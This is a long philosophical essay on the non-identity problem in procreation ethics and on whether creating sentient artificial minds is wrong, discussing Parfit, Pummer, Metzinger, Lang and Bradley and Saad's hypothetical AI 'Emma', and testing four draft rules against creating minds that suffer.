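These laws are also easier to justify than similar restrictions on human parents would be. A breeder who may not produce flat-faced animals loses a look that he or his customers like, whereas a couple who may not have a child could lose one of the most important relationships of their lives. A state that decided which inherited conditions made a child unfit to be born would also be practising eugenics, and many disabled people would take it as a judgment on their own lives. Judges raised a similar worry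 about wrongful-life damages. The Supreme Court of California reasonably doubted that paying for a disabled child's needs denies the value of her life, but the worry is much more serious when a law would have prevented her birth.

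## The non-identity problem

A ban on breeding flat-faced dogs replaces the dogs that breeders would have produced with different, healthier ones. Many attempts to improve the lives of future people similarly replace those people with others, because changing the conditions people will live in usually changes who will exist.

### Why existence depends on timing

Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If another sperm had fertilised the egg, the parents would have had a different child, as distinct from the first as a sibling would be. Eggs and sperm don't live long, so a couple who wait a few months will almost certainly have a different child from the one they would have had straight away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even after a split second's delay, a different sperm would probably fertilise the egg. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness"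 of existence, and Parfit asked how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

In one of Parfit's cases, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. She is too young to be a good mother, but the child's life will be worth living. We might advise her to wait for her child's sake. But a child she had at 24 would come from a different egg and so be a different child, and waiting would not benefit the child she would have now. When we say waiting would be better for "her child", we mean whoever turns out to be her child, and no particular person gets a better start in life.

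The same problem arises on a larger scale when a community chooses to use up its natural resources instead of conserving them. In Parfit's version, people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. The policy also affects whom people meet and when they have children, so the people in the depleted world would not have existed if the community had conserved. *Persons in Prospect* describes such people reading by candlelight and having to admit that their ancestors could not have saved any resources for them.

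### Three claims that conflict

The young mother's choice brings out a conflict between three plausible claims:

1. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone.
2. Creating someone whose life is worth living is not bad for her, provided that she could not have had a better life.
3. It can be wrong to create someone whose life is worth living when it would have been easy to create someone else with a better life.

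If the girl's choice harms nobody else, the first two claims imply that she does nothing wrong, but the third implies that she may well do wrong. So at least one of the claims must be false.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) sharpens the conflict by comparing two women. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that has no effects until it kills the child at 40. Clare will have such a child if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to 80. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers.

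### Comparing outcomes

Many philosophers reject the first claim and compare how well people's lives would go in each outcome, whoever those people are. Parfit originally suggested a principle, Q, on which, if the same number of people would exist either way, the outcome whose people have a lower quality of life is worse. Q explains why Clare should wait. Parfit also thought that the reasons against lowering the quality of future lives are just as strong when the choice makes no particular person worse off. Others accept a "Two-Tier View", on which the reasons in such cases are weaker.

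Q doesn't apply when the outcomes being compared contain different numbers of people. The obvious way to extend it is to adopt the total view, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

By 2017 Parfit thought he had been wrong to look for an impersonal principle. He borrowed McMahan's idea that existing can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. According to his Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it would benefit people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Clare's first possible child would benefit from 40 years of life, but the second would benefit more from 80.

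The Wide Principle explains the value of outcomes by what is good for people, but it conflicts with the procreative asymmetry. Parfit holds that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could instead act in a way that is not worse for anyone, violates no one's rights and has no other moral flaw. Suppose pressing a button would create only Bobby, who would live 60 happy years without suffering. If those years would be a great benefit to him, not pressing the button seems to make things go much worse, and pressing it has no obvious flaw. Parfit's principle would then require us to press it. Anyone who thinks we may choose not to create Bobby needs either a different principle about wrongness or a different answer to the non-identity problem.

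### Harms and rights

Harman and Shiffrin reject the second claim because they think creating a person can harm her without making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Other philosophers say creating a person can violate her rights. In Kavka's example, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not have existed without the contract, but the couple seem to violate its right not to be a slave.

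The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this couple with two slaves who can't escape and whose child would also be born into slavery. It seems harsh to condemn them for having a child, even though that child's right would be violated too. So a violated right does not seem enough to make creating someone wrong.

Parfit raises a similar objection to every answer of this kind. If Clare's act were wrong because of what it did to her child, Sarah's act would be wrong too. The only difference is that Clare could have had another child who lived to 80.

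Harman has a good reply. She counts early death as a harm, so both women harm their children, which gives them a reason not to conceive. But on her account, a benefit can't justify a harm if refraining would have given someone else a similar benefit. Sarah can therefore appeal to her child's 40 good years, but Clare can't, because she could have had another child instead. This reply works only if the worse-off child is harmed. If one child would simply be less cheerful than the other, there may be no harm to justify.

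### Blaming the creator

In *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, Bramble looks for the wrong in the creator's character. His main example is Wilma, whom the philosopher David Boonin invented. If Wilma conceives now, her child will have a serious disability but a life worth living. If she first takes a pill every day for two months, she will have a different child, who will be healthy. She finds the pills inconvenient and conceives at once.

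Bramble argues that Wilma's act is wrong because of the bad character trait it reveals. His evidence is that the act seems just as wrong if, by a fluke, the child turns out healthy, or if Wilma tries to conceive and fails. In the last case, there is no child she could have harmed or wronged.

The flukes may show only that luck doesn't excuse her. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody also acts wrongly, but the reason not to speed is that children might be hurt. Bramble's explanation can't appeal to this kind of reason, because the disability doesn't make any child worse off than that child would otherwise have been.

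It is easy to find a bad trait in most people who act like Wilma. They may be willing to hurt a child for a trivial gain, or they may never have thought about the child at all. Bramble also considers a Wilma who plans to take the pills for her child's sake but changes her mind when a trainee doctor explains the non-identity problem to her. Bramble suggests that this Wilma is emotionally cold, since most people would still be upset at the thought of their child's disability, and that her coldness could spread to others and make their lives worse. This explanation is strange because it makes her influence on her friends matter more morally than her child's disability. Bramble accepts that if Wilma lived a solitary life and influenced nobody, she might have no reason to wait.

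If the wrong lies in the creator's attitude, the same choice can also be right for one person and wrong for another. David Wasserman defends the view that parents do no wrong by having the less happy child if they object on principle to testing embryos and care properly about what their child will face. This is a reasonable account of blame, but it doesn't help someone who already cares about Amy and Bobby decide which of them to create.

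### Accepting that nobody does wrong

Boonin rejects the third claim and concludes that Wilma does nothing wrong. He admits that this is implausible, and that his conclusion about another case is even more implausible. In that case, a wealthy society chooses an energy source that will make its members slightly richer, knowing that toxic waste will leak after 500 years and kill tens of thousands of people. Those people would not have existed if the society had chosen a safer source, and their lives are worth living until the leak kills them. Boonin has to say that the choice isn't wrong on their account.

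He argues that we misjudge these cases because they are so unusual. When people are badly off, someone or something has normally made them worse off than they could have been, and we wrongly assume the same in these cases. This could explain a first reaction, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why philosophers who have studied the distinction for decades still think it wrong to deplete the world's resources.

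Boonin also compares Wilma with someone who doesn't give a small sum that would save a distant child's life. Most people think it would be better to give the money but not wrong to keep it. Parfit replies that this comparison concerns how much we can be morally required to sacrifice. To find out whether an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone, we should consider a choice in which the better option requires no sacrifice. Pressing the button for Bobby takes no more effort than pressing the one for Amy, so a person who chooses Amy doesn't have the excuse available to someone who keeps the money.

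The philosopher David Heyd goes further than Boonin and denies that a child's interests can make it wrong to create that child, even if the child will be miserable. Few people will accept this view, since it also applies to Zeke.

### Amy or Bobby

Pummer's view gives the verdict that most people want in the third test case, and it does so without appealing to the value of outcomes. In that case, Bobby would be as happy as Amy without her six months of suffering, and creating no one is also an option. Pummer compares the options in pairs:

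| Comparison | Requiring reasons | Permitting reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy or no one | Favour no one, because Amy would suffer | Amy's 60 happy years favour creating her | Either is permissible |
| Bobby or no one | None | Bobby's 60 happy years favour creating him | Either is permissible |
| Amy or Bobby | Favour Bobby, because Amy would suffer | None for Amy, who would be no happier than Bobby | Amy is wrong |

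An act is wrong if it fails against even one alternative, so it is wrong to create Amy when all three options are available. We may create Bobby or no one.

Creating Amy would add 60 years of happiness compared with creating no one, but none compared with creating Bobby, so only the first comparison gives us permission to create her. The result is the same if Bobby would suffer for one month, since Amy would still suffer five months longer and have no more happy years. If Bobby would have only 40 happy years and a month of suffering, Amy's extra 20 happy years would give us some permission to choose her, but Pummer leaves open whether it would be enough.

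If only whole-life totals count, as Thomas holds, there is no requiring reason against creating Amy, and adding the option of creating Bobby doesn't produce one. On the total view, there is more reason to create Bobby, but only because his happiness also counts as a reason to create him. The total view and Pummer's view also differ over the choice between a life of 60 happy years and one of 61 happy years plus a year of suffering. If happiness and suffering have equal weight and the lives belong to different people, the two options are equally good on the total view. On Pummer's view, the year of suffering is a reason to choose the painless life, and the extra happy year may or may not be enough to permit choosing the other.

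Matthew Hanser has an objection to Harman that also seems to apply here. Suppose we can save either Dylan, whose future contains 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering, or Ester, whose future contains the same happiness and no suffering. Many people think it is permissible to save Dylan. Yet Dylan's future compares with Ester's exactly as Amy's compares with Bobby's.

Pummer replies that Dylan already exists and would have a complaint if we let him die. This gives us a strong requiring reason to save him in particular, which in Pummer's view also permits us to choose him over Ester. Nobody has a complaint if we don't create Amy, so we have no similar reason to choose her. This is a good reply for anyone who already accepts Narveson's point about complaints, but someone who thinks we have a reason to create Amy for her own sake will find the two cases harder to separate.

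Pummer doesn't decide whether creating Amy *wrongs her* when Bobby is available. Amy's complaint makes the act wrong, but she has no complaint about her life as a whole. If the act doesn't wrong her, an act can be wrong without wronging anyone, and it is less clear that her creator owes her an apology or a remedy.

### Lives that differ only in happiness

Now suppose neither life contains suffering, and Amy would have 40 happy years while Bobby would have 60. On Pummer's view, we may create either of them, because Amy would have no suffering to complain of and Bobby can't complain of not existing. If the choice were instead between giving Amy 40 happy years or 60, we would have to give her 60, because she could complain about the missing 20.

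Many people also think it is wrong to create a less happy person when we could create a happier one instead. McMahan, in *Conflicting Intuitions About Causing People to Exist*, describes the common intuition that if someone is going to exist, there is a strong moral reason to make it a better-off person. Frick agrees that we should choose the happier person, but this doesn't follow from his requirement that anyone we create have a life worth living, since both people would have one. Pummer reports that Frick adds the principle that, when options are judged by standards of the same kind, we should prefer the one that meets its own standard more fully. Pummer replies that this principle can't explain the wrong by anything bad for a particular person.

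*Couldn't Be Happier* (2024) questions the intuition itself, on the grounds that if we choose between two future people only by comparing their welfare, we may be valuing them only for that welfare. This objection resembles Frick's complaint that the total view treats people as containers for welfare, and it is no more conclusive. A doctor who gives the last dose of a drug to the patient it will help more doesn't thereby value her patients only for their welfare.

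Pummer's own defense is that we can't easily imagine a life with no suffering at all, so our intuitions about the painless Amy are unreliable. He also denies that she could complain of having too little happiness. Suppose that opening your fridge for a slice of watermelon would create someone who lives for one pleasant day on a remote island, wants nothing more and dies peacefully at sunset. If having far less happiness than normal were grounds for a serious complaint, it would be wrong to open the fridge, and Pummer thinks it isn't wrong.

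This defense is fairly convincing about painless lives, but it doesn't help when both people would suffer equally. Suppose that Amy would have 40 happy years, Bobby would have 60, and each would suffer for six months. We can easily imagine these lives, and choosing Amy still seems wrong. The reasons based on suffering cancel out, so Pummer's three claims alone would permit choosing Amy. He gets the more plausible verdict from his Silencing Principle. Bobby's extra 20 happy years permit choosing him over Amy, so they also weaken the reason not to create him. The reason not to create Amy keeps its full strength, so it is now the stronger of the two and favors choosing Bobby.

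Real cases usually resemble this one. A vaccination programme that lets future people live to 60 instead of 40 gives them more happiness but also more months of illness and grief. Suppose the longer lives contain nine months of suffering and the shorter ones six. Pummer's view can require the programme if 20 extra years of happiness silence more than three months of suffering. Clare's case is similar, because a child who lives to 80 will probably suffer more in total than one who dies at 40.

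The Silencing Principle gives the right verdict here but seems to give it for the wrong reason. It implies that we may choose the shorter of two painless lives, but that this choice becomes wrong if we add the same single pinprick to each life. It also implies that the strength of our reason to choose Bobby depends on how much Amy would suffer, and that once his own suffering is fully silenced, this reason is no stronger if he would have 600 happy years instead of 60. It is more natural to think that we should choose him because his life would be so much better, as the Wide Principle implies.

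So the flaw in Pummer's view affects the comparison of happiness, not suffering. His explanation of why we should not choose a life with six avoidable months of suffering doesn't need the Silencing Principle.

### How an added option makes an act wrong

The possibility of creating Bobby can make it wrong to create Amy, even though Bobby might never exist. Parfit has a parallel case about rescue. We may refuse to save a stranger if doing so would put us at great risk, and saving him would be admirable. But if we could save him and another stranger at the same risk, it would be wrong to save only the first. This would be just as good for him as before, but we would have no excuse for leaving the other stranger to die.

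Amy's happiness similarly justifies her suffering only as long as we could not have brought about such happiness without the suffering. Once creating Bobby becomes an option, we have to answer the same complaint from Amy differently.

This has an awkward consequence for someone who is willing to create Amy but refuses to create Bobby. She isn't permitted to create Amy, so unless she changes her mind, she has to create no one. Amy then has no complaint, but on the total view the world loses a good life because a better option was available. A defender of Pummer can reply that this person is free to create Bobby and that her unwillingness doesn't remove the option.

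A better option may be unavailable, as it is for Sarah, or may require a serious sacrifice. If Wilma could have a healthy child only by undergoing dangerous surgery, the danger would give her a permitting reason to have the disabled child instead, just as the woman outside the burning building may stay there because of the burns she would suffer by going in. The inconvenience of taking pills for two months is more like that of getting muddy shoes, which is too minor to give her such a reason.

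Small benefits to other people don't justify avoidable suffering either. Pummer adds a second button to his case about Fred's toe, which would create Bobby and do nothing for Fred. He thinks it is wrong to create Amy and save the toe when both buttons are available, because Amy's happiness no longer stops her six months of suffering from counting against creating her, and that suffering matters more than a broken toe.

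### When the numbers differ too

Most large decisions change how many people will exist as well as who they will be. Parfit thinks we can often ignore this, because we usually can't predict whether an act will raise or lower the number. When we can predict it, the impersonal views conflict. An average view avoids the total view's Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that we should not create a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. It also implies that adding miserable people improves a world in which everyone else is even more miserable. Parfit finally proposed that an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more, but he did not say how to balance the two.

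Pummer's view works well for large groups of roughly equal size. Suppose the people who would exist if we depleted resources would suffer more, and be no happier, than the different people who would exist if we conserved them. Depleting is then like creating many Amys instead of many Bobbys, and it is wrong. When the groups differ in size, the result depends on how complaints and permissions add up across people, which Pummer leaves open.

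Suppose we can create either Amy, who would have 60 happy years and six months of suffering, or ten other people, who would each have 60 happy years and one month of suffering. Each of the ten would be better off than Amy, but together they would suffer for ten months. If we simply add up the suffering, it counts in favour of creating Amy. The ten would also have 540 more years of happiness in total, which seems more than enough to permit creating them instead.

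The Silencing Principle could then turn this permission into a conditional requirement. Suppose that each of the ten would suffer for six months, as Amy would. If their extra happiness silenced more than nine tenths of their combined suffering, the reason against creating them would be weaker than the reason against creating her. Her happiness would not make it permissible to choose her over them, so creating Amy alone would be wrong. We would still be permitted to create no one, but if we created anyone, we would have to create the ten. This requirement is close to the duty to create happy people that Pummer set out to avoid.

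He could prevent this by letting extra happiness silence suffering only when it comes from individuals being better off, not from there being more of them. Some philosophers similarly limit the duty to create better-off people to cases where we can replace each worse-off person with one better-off person. Under such a limit, Bobby can replace Amy, and Clare's later child can replace her earlier one. But we would need another principle to choose between a thousand people with some pain in their lives and nine hundred with none.

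## Artificial minds and the comparison with having children

Parents can wait for a better time to conceive, but they can't choose a child who will never suffer. People who build artificial minds might one day be able to create one that never suffers, and might also decide what it wants and whether it is glad to exist. Some philosophers would forbid the creation of sentient AI, which can feel pleasure or pain. Anyone who agrees with them but approves of having children has to find a morally important difference between the two.

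### Calls for a ban

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He thinks we should never risk increasing total suffering without a very good reason. Since we have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines, we can't calculate how much conscious machines would suffer. They might outnumber humans one day, and we might be unable to undo what we had started. Metzinger wants researchers to study suffering in the meantime, and their findings could shorten or extend the ban.

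*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, a 2024 reply, describes this argument as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering and claims that the argument contains a category error.

Metzinger claims only that there is a risk of machine suffering, which he expects could be very unlike ours. Much of his argument therefore does not depend on machines being able to suffer as humans do.

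The Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes designing AI that would deserve personhood. This position differs from Metzinger's ban, because a mind as simple as a mouse's could suffer without deserving to be treated as a person.

In a later article, *Applied ethics* (2025), Metzinger says we don't know whether conscious machines will ever exist, or whether some already do. He thinks the most immediate danger is that many people will believe machines are conscious when they very likely aren't. He also cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long's estimate that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is much higher than 0.1 per cent. That doesn't make such minds likely, but Metzinger thinks the chance is large enough to require caution.

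### Do the same arguments condemn parents?

In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) examines three arguments against creating AI that might be conscious. He concludes that each one, applied consistently, implies that having children is at best morally problematic.

Metzinger's principle about risk could apply to having children as well as to creating artificial minds, because every conception risks adding suffering to the world and no couple can calculate how much their child will suffer. A parent could answer that a child's good life is a very good reason to take the risk, but the maker of a happy machine could give the same reason.

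The parent's better answer is that we know far more about how human lives go. A couple can learn from billions of human lives, including those of their own relatives, while the first people to make a conscious machine would have no such record. This justifies treating the two cases differently for now, but the gap would shrink as we learned more about artificial minds.

Metzinger may not mind if his reasoning counts against having children. He says a being has a "Schopenhauerian self-model", after the pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer, if its way of representing itself produces more suffering than joy over its life. He assumes that almost all conscious humans have one. If joy and suffering were all that mattered and had equal weight, almost all human lives would be miserable. He cites research on negative emotions and self-deception but, like Benatar, doesn't estimate how far people overrate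 their lives. Someone who thinks most children have good lives can reject his assumption about humans and still accept his argument from ignorance.

Chomanski also argues that antinatalists can accept the creation of some conscious AI. Benatar's exception for painless lives suggests one way, since he thinks a life like Bobby's is neither a harm nor a benefit. A machine that could feel pleasure but never pain would be in the same position, so an antinatalist could accept building it while objecting to every human birth.

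### What a child can be expected to endorse

Lang defends "anti-AI-natalism", the view that creating sentient AI is wrong because of the risks to the AI itself. Lang does so without accepting antinatalism about humans, starting from Shiffrin's objection to imposing harm without consent. Lang thinks this objection fails against parents, because they can reasonably expect that their child will later endorse having been created, without being deluded. The makers of sentient AI can't reasonably expect this, so the objection succeeds against them.

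The contrast depends on whether expected endorsement can substitute for consent. Singh (2019), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, draws on Shiffrin to argue that parents can't justify having a child by assuming that the child would consent. If Singh's argument also applies to endorsement, Lang's defense of parents fails, and Lang's objection applies to both kinds of creation. Harman's cases of the rapist and the Nazis raise a similar doubt, because the victims' later attitudes didn't make the crimes permissible.

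Lang can reply that the criminals could have left their victims alone, whereas parents can only predict what their child will think. This is reasonable, but it makes the child's expected endorsement one reason to create her rather than a substitute for her permission.

Some beings can't endorse their creation. A healthy dog may have a very good life, but it can't consider whether it is glad that someone bred its parents. If endorsement were necessary, breeding any dog would be wrong. But if a good life can justify creating a dog without its endorsement, it might also justify creating a simple AI that enjoyed its life but couldn't reflect on it. Lang would then have to rely on our ignorance of whether the AI's life would be good.

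### Minds designed to approve of themselves

Engineers might try to meet Lang's condition by building a mind that is certain to endorse its existence. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that wants above all to dive into the sun and send back what it learns. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Sun Probe as knowing and joyfully affirming that its makers gave it this desire, and as taking immense pleasure in completing its mission.

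Sun Probe doesn't seem deluded in the ordinary sense, because it understands how it came to exist and what will happen to it. If its endorsement is good enough, its makers could be more confident than any parent that their creation will approve of its life. If its endorsement isn't good enough because someone else shaped its values, we need to explain why human endorsement is better, since parents also shape their children's values. Metzinger thinks evolution has given us an "existence bias", which makes us try to stay alive even when this isn't in our interest.

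One difference is how much evidence a being's endorsement of its life gives us that the life is good. Suppose nine in ten people with good lives would say they were glad to exist, and half of those with miserable lives would say the same. When a person says she is glad to exist, the odds that her life is good rather than miserable rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Now suppose engineers build a mind that will say it is glad to exist whatever happens to it. The factor is then 1, so its statement is no evidence either way about whether its life is good.

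These figures are invented, but they show why human endorsement can be biased and still be useful evidence. A designed endorsement could be useful too, if the engineers left the mind able to withdraw it when its life went badly. But then they could no longer guarantee the endorsement, which was what made the design attractive. Lang's claim is most convincing if it means that we can't yet expect an AI's endorsement of its life to depend on whether that life is good.

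A mind can also endorse a good life and still lack something it ought to have. According to Bradley and Saad, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if Sun Probe's mission were trivial, its willingness to die for it would show a lack of self-respect, and creating it would be wrong. They also think its makers may owe it a chance to reflect on its values and change them. A mind that did so might stop endorsing its existence, so its makers would need to be ready to change how they treated it.

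### Emma and the six differences from parenthood

Bradley and Saad describe one method of creating an artificial mind and argue that the makers would wrong that mind in at least ten ways. They don't object to every method. In their story, a company called OpenMind creates Emma in 2080 by combining scans of thousands of human brains into a working computer model. Emma begins in an incoherent state and passes through something like dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, OpenMind tests whether she will act against human interests. It deceives her about where she is, exposes her to bereavement and betrayal, and erases her memory when she makes the wrong choices. This stage lasts less than two calendar years but about ten million years of Emma's own time.

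The testing is meant to align the AI system, which means making sure its goals fit human values. Bradley and Saad accept that releasing an unaligned Emma would be dangerous. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should wait until they have solved the ethical problems. They apply much of this reasoning to advanced successors of today's language models too, as long as there is a non-negligible chance that those systems have interests.

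Under the heading "wrongful creation", they list six differences between what OpenMind does and what parents usually do:

1. OpenMind creates Emma because she will be useful, not because it plans to love her or make her happy for her own sake.
2. It can foresee that it will harm her, and that most of the harm won't be for her benefit.
3. Because she lives through many millennia of processing, she will suffer far more harm than a typical person.
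4. It may have to create and destroy many unaligned versions of her to get one that is aligned.
5. OpenMind is a company, so creating Emma doesn't give it anything like the good that raising a child gives a parent.
6. Respect for personal freedom doesn't support a right to create Emma, because OpenMind admits that she would be dangerous and that it would have to restrict her own freedom to reproduce.

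Bradley and Saad claim that these differences together make it plausible that OpenMind wrongs Emma. Someone can accept this and still think it is permissible for most people to have children. But the differences concern one company and one method, so they don't settle whether all sentient AI should be forbidden.

### If the minds' lives were good

OpenMind could defend itself the way we might defend creating Amy. It could say that Emma's life is good on balance, and that it could not have created her without the safety tests. It could even add large amounts of pleasure to make up for the harm.

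Bradley and Saad answer that companies are unlikely to pay for this, just as most people buy cheap meat from animals that have not had happy lives. They also quote Schwitzgebel's point that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. The comparison isn't exact, because the colleague would have existed without your help, but it partly fits how OpenMind treats Emma after creating her. In Kavka's case of the child conceived for slavery, the child's good life doesn't entitle anyone to keep it as a slave. Similarly, once Emma exists, OpenMind needs a reason for each painful test beyond her being lucky to be alive.

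The reason her life was good determines how many of the six differences would remain. The first concerns OpenMind's motives, and a company could build happy minds purely for profit. This would violate Weinberg's Motivation Restriction, because the company wouldn't intend to love them. But parents often have mixed motives, and a child conceived partly to help on the farm may still have loving parents. A company that took on binding duties of care would be more like those parents than like OpenMind, whatever its shareholders wanted.

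The second difference would remain as long as Emma's good life included harm that the company imposed for other people's benefit. Amy's six months of suffering might come from illnesses that her parents tried to prevent. If a company caused six months of suffering to test its product, the amount would be the same, but the suffering would be a means to the company's goal. McMahan's distinction between means and side effects suggests that this needs a stronger justification.

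The third can remain even in a very good life. Suppose a mind lives for 1,000 years of its own time, with 950 happy years and 50 years of nothing but suffering. If suffering has three times the weight of happiness, the total is 950 − 150 = 800, far more than any human life could have. The mind also suffers for 50 years, longer than almost any human does. But suffering takes up 5 per cent of its life, the same share as in an 80-year human life with four bad years. Anyone who permits that human life because its happiness is large in proportion to its suffering should permit the longer one too, unless some suffering is bad enough to outweigh any amount of happiness.

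The fourth difference is harder to remove, because the discarded versions of Emma may be different individuals. If the final Emma is happy and an earlier one was confused, frightened and then deleted, they resemble Albert and Zara. Bradley and Saad say that a benefit to one version can't make up for a wrong to another, just as giving a present to a stranger can't make up for stealing from someone else. Pummer would give some weight to the happiness of others, so a huge number of happy Emmas might justify a few miserable ones. It would be better to avoid creating conscious test versions. If that is impossible, we have to count their lives when we decide whether the project is permissible.

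The fifth difference, the missing parental good, would remain however happy Emma was, but it matters only if the creator's own interests help to justify creation, as they do on Weinberg's view. On Pummer's view, Emma's happiness can make it permissible to create her even if nobody else gains, so the missing good isn't an objection. People might also have a similar interest in raising an artificial child, which would weaken the contrast with parents.

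The last difference also has little to do with how good Emma's life would be. If she would endanger the public, the government has a reason to stop OpenMind from creating her, even if she would be delighted to exist. The danger would justify forbidding her creation without showing that creating her would wrong her.

Someone who permits parenthood can therefore consistently forbid projects like OpenMind's. An absolute prohibition is harder to defend on these grounds, because a careful creator might produce a happy, harmless mind without subjecting it to tests or discarding other minds. The strongest reason to forbid that attempt is that nobody yet knows how to tell whether it has succeeded.

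### Taking the pain out

If engineers could build minds that were as happy as Amy but felt no pain, their choice would resemble the one between Amy and Bobby. On Pummer's view, it would be wrong to create a mind that suffers instead. If engineers could remove the pain from a mind that already existed, the non-identity problem wouldn't arise, because the same mind would be better off.

Saad and Bradley proposed a way of doing this in 2022, which they called Access Monitor Prevent. The idea is to create only those advanced digital minds whose experiences we can work out, watch what state each mind is in, and stop it from entering states that involve suffering. To work out the experiences, they use an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers:

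1. Imagine replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, while she looks at a red apple.
2. If the apple looks green to her at the end, her experience must have changed between two nearby stages.
3. By switching back and forth between those stages, we could make her experience flip between red and green.
4. The chips do everything the neurons did, so she would keep saying that nothing had changed.
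5. It is implausible that a rational person would fail to notice such a change. So a digital brain that works in the same way as hers has the same experiences.

If the argument is sound, we can tell when such a digital brain is in pain, because it will be in the same functional state as a human in pain. Someone who thinks only living cells can produce experience won't accept step 5. The method also covers only minds we could reach from a normal human brain by gradual changes of this kind, so it suits copies of human brains better than systems like today's language models, which work very differently.

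In the story, Emma is modelled on human brains but spends much of her training in states that no normal human brain is ever in. Bradley and Saad accept that monitoring would be unreliable in those states, and that there may be no other way to give her useful abilities. They also point out that a company has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. Disabling Emma's pain centre might reduce her suffering, but it could also damage her ability to function.

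Metzinger considers changing the design of the mind more deeply. He gives four conditions that he thinks are necessary for suffering:

- The system is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- Some of its states feel bad, so that it wants them to end.
- It can't experience those states as mere representations, and so can't distance itself from them.

If Metzinger is right, blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. For example, engineers could give a robot a signal that made it avoid damage, but let it experience the signal as information about a machine rather than as its own pain. Metzinger reports that the researchers Agarwal and Edelman worry this would require more computation and might make the system less efficient. He also warns that suffering could become commercially attractive if it helped AI systems learn faster.

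*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) reviews and questions the possibility of keeping the function of pain without the suffering. Even if a harmless warning could replace bodily pain, other suffering might be harder to remove. Metzinger imagines a machine that is hurt to discover that its makers regard it as a commodity. We could prevent this by making it unable to care how others treat it, but that might also remove something good, its ability to value their respect, just as removing grief might remove love.

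So design doesn't guarantee that Bobby will be available, but it does give creators a duty that parents don't have in the same form. They must find out whether the pain is necessary before they build a mind that will feel it. Parents can reasonably say that every life contains some suffering, but this is a poor answer from an engineer who has not tried to prevent it.

### Painless minds as a reason to have children

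The possibility of better minds could also count in favour of human procreation. Gould's *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism* (2021) considers the suggestion that humanity should eventually hand over to a new kind of intelligent being. If it should, we may be obliged not to go extinct until those beings have emerged, which would require people to keep having children for now. Gould argues that antinatalists should therefore revise some of their best-known claims.

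Kirk Lougheed replied in 2023 that this misunderstands Benatar's asymmetry. Benatar's argument doesn't depend on weighing the harms of human life against its benefits, so the prospect of very happy minds can't make it permissible to create a child who will suffer today.

Lougheed makes Benatar sound stricter than he is, because Benatar allows that other people's interests may sometimes outweigh a minor harm to a child. But this exception doesn't help Gould's suggestion, because on Benatar's view it wouldn't be bad if the happy machines never existed, so we don't need to create children to prevent that. On the total view, those machines could be a strong reason to keep humanity going, but someone who holds that view already thinks good human lives improve the world.

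Even then, the children who suffered would not be the ones who enjoyed the painless future. If their own lives were good, we could defend creating them as we defend creating Amy. If some of their lives were miserable, we would be asking them to bear that misery so that other beings could be happy, as Zara does for Albert.

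## Four rules a prohibition could state, tested on the same cases

Someone drafting a law against creating minds that suffer has to decide whether it should apply to a couple planning a child as well as to a company like OpenMind. The main candidates each fit into one sentence:

1. *The no-suffering rule.* No one shall create a mind that will suffer.
2. *The worth-living rule.* No one shall create a mind whose life will contain evils that outweigh its goods for that mind.
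3. *The avoidable-pain rule.* No one shall create a mind whose life will be miserable, or a mind that will suffer when the creator could instead create one that is at least as happy and suffers less.
4. *The conditional rule.* No one shall create a mind that may suffer unless its life is likely to be worth living, its risk of a miserable life is below the legal limit, and the creator has secured the means to care for it and to remedy harm.

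The no-suffering rule is based on Benatar's claim that any pain makes coming into existence a harm, although Benatar would allow some exceptions. The worth-living rule applies the reasoning behind wrongful-life suits, especially Feinberg's test. The avoidable-pain rule adds a comparison with the other beings the creator could have made, which is how Pummer answers the non-identity problem. The conditional rule responds to Shiffrin's objection about consent and to Weinberg's account of procreation as a risk.

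The table shows how the rules apply to the five cases, assuming that the creator knows the facts of each case. A mind counts as one that "will" suffer only if the creator is practically certain of it.

| Case | No-suffering rule | Worth-living rule | Avoidable-pain rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows if the creator meets the conditions |
| Zeke | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
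| Amy or Bobby | Forbids Amy, allows Bobby | Allows either | Forbids Amy, allows Bobby | Allows Bobby, and Amy if the creator meets the conditions |
| Albert and Zara | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| The uncertain life | Allows | Allows | Allows | Depends on the risk limit and the remedy |

All four rules forbid creating Zeke or Zara. They disagree about Amy, about the choice between Amy and Bobby, and about the uncertain life.

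### Ordinary parents and the human exemption

Every child will suffer at some time, so the no-suffering rule forbids having children. Legislators who wanted to keep the rule for machines would have to exempt humans.

Metzinger avoids the problem by limiting his proposed ban to consciousness on "post-biotic carrier systems", which roughly means machines. This allows people to have children, but it also forbids creating a conscious machine that never suffers, which the no-suffering rule allows.

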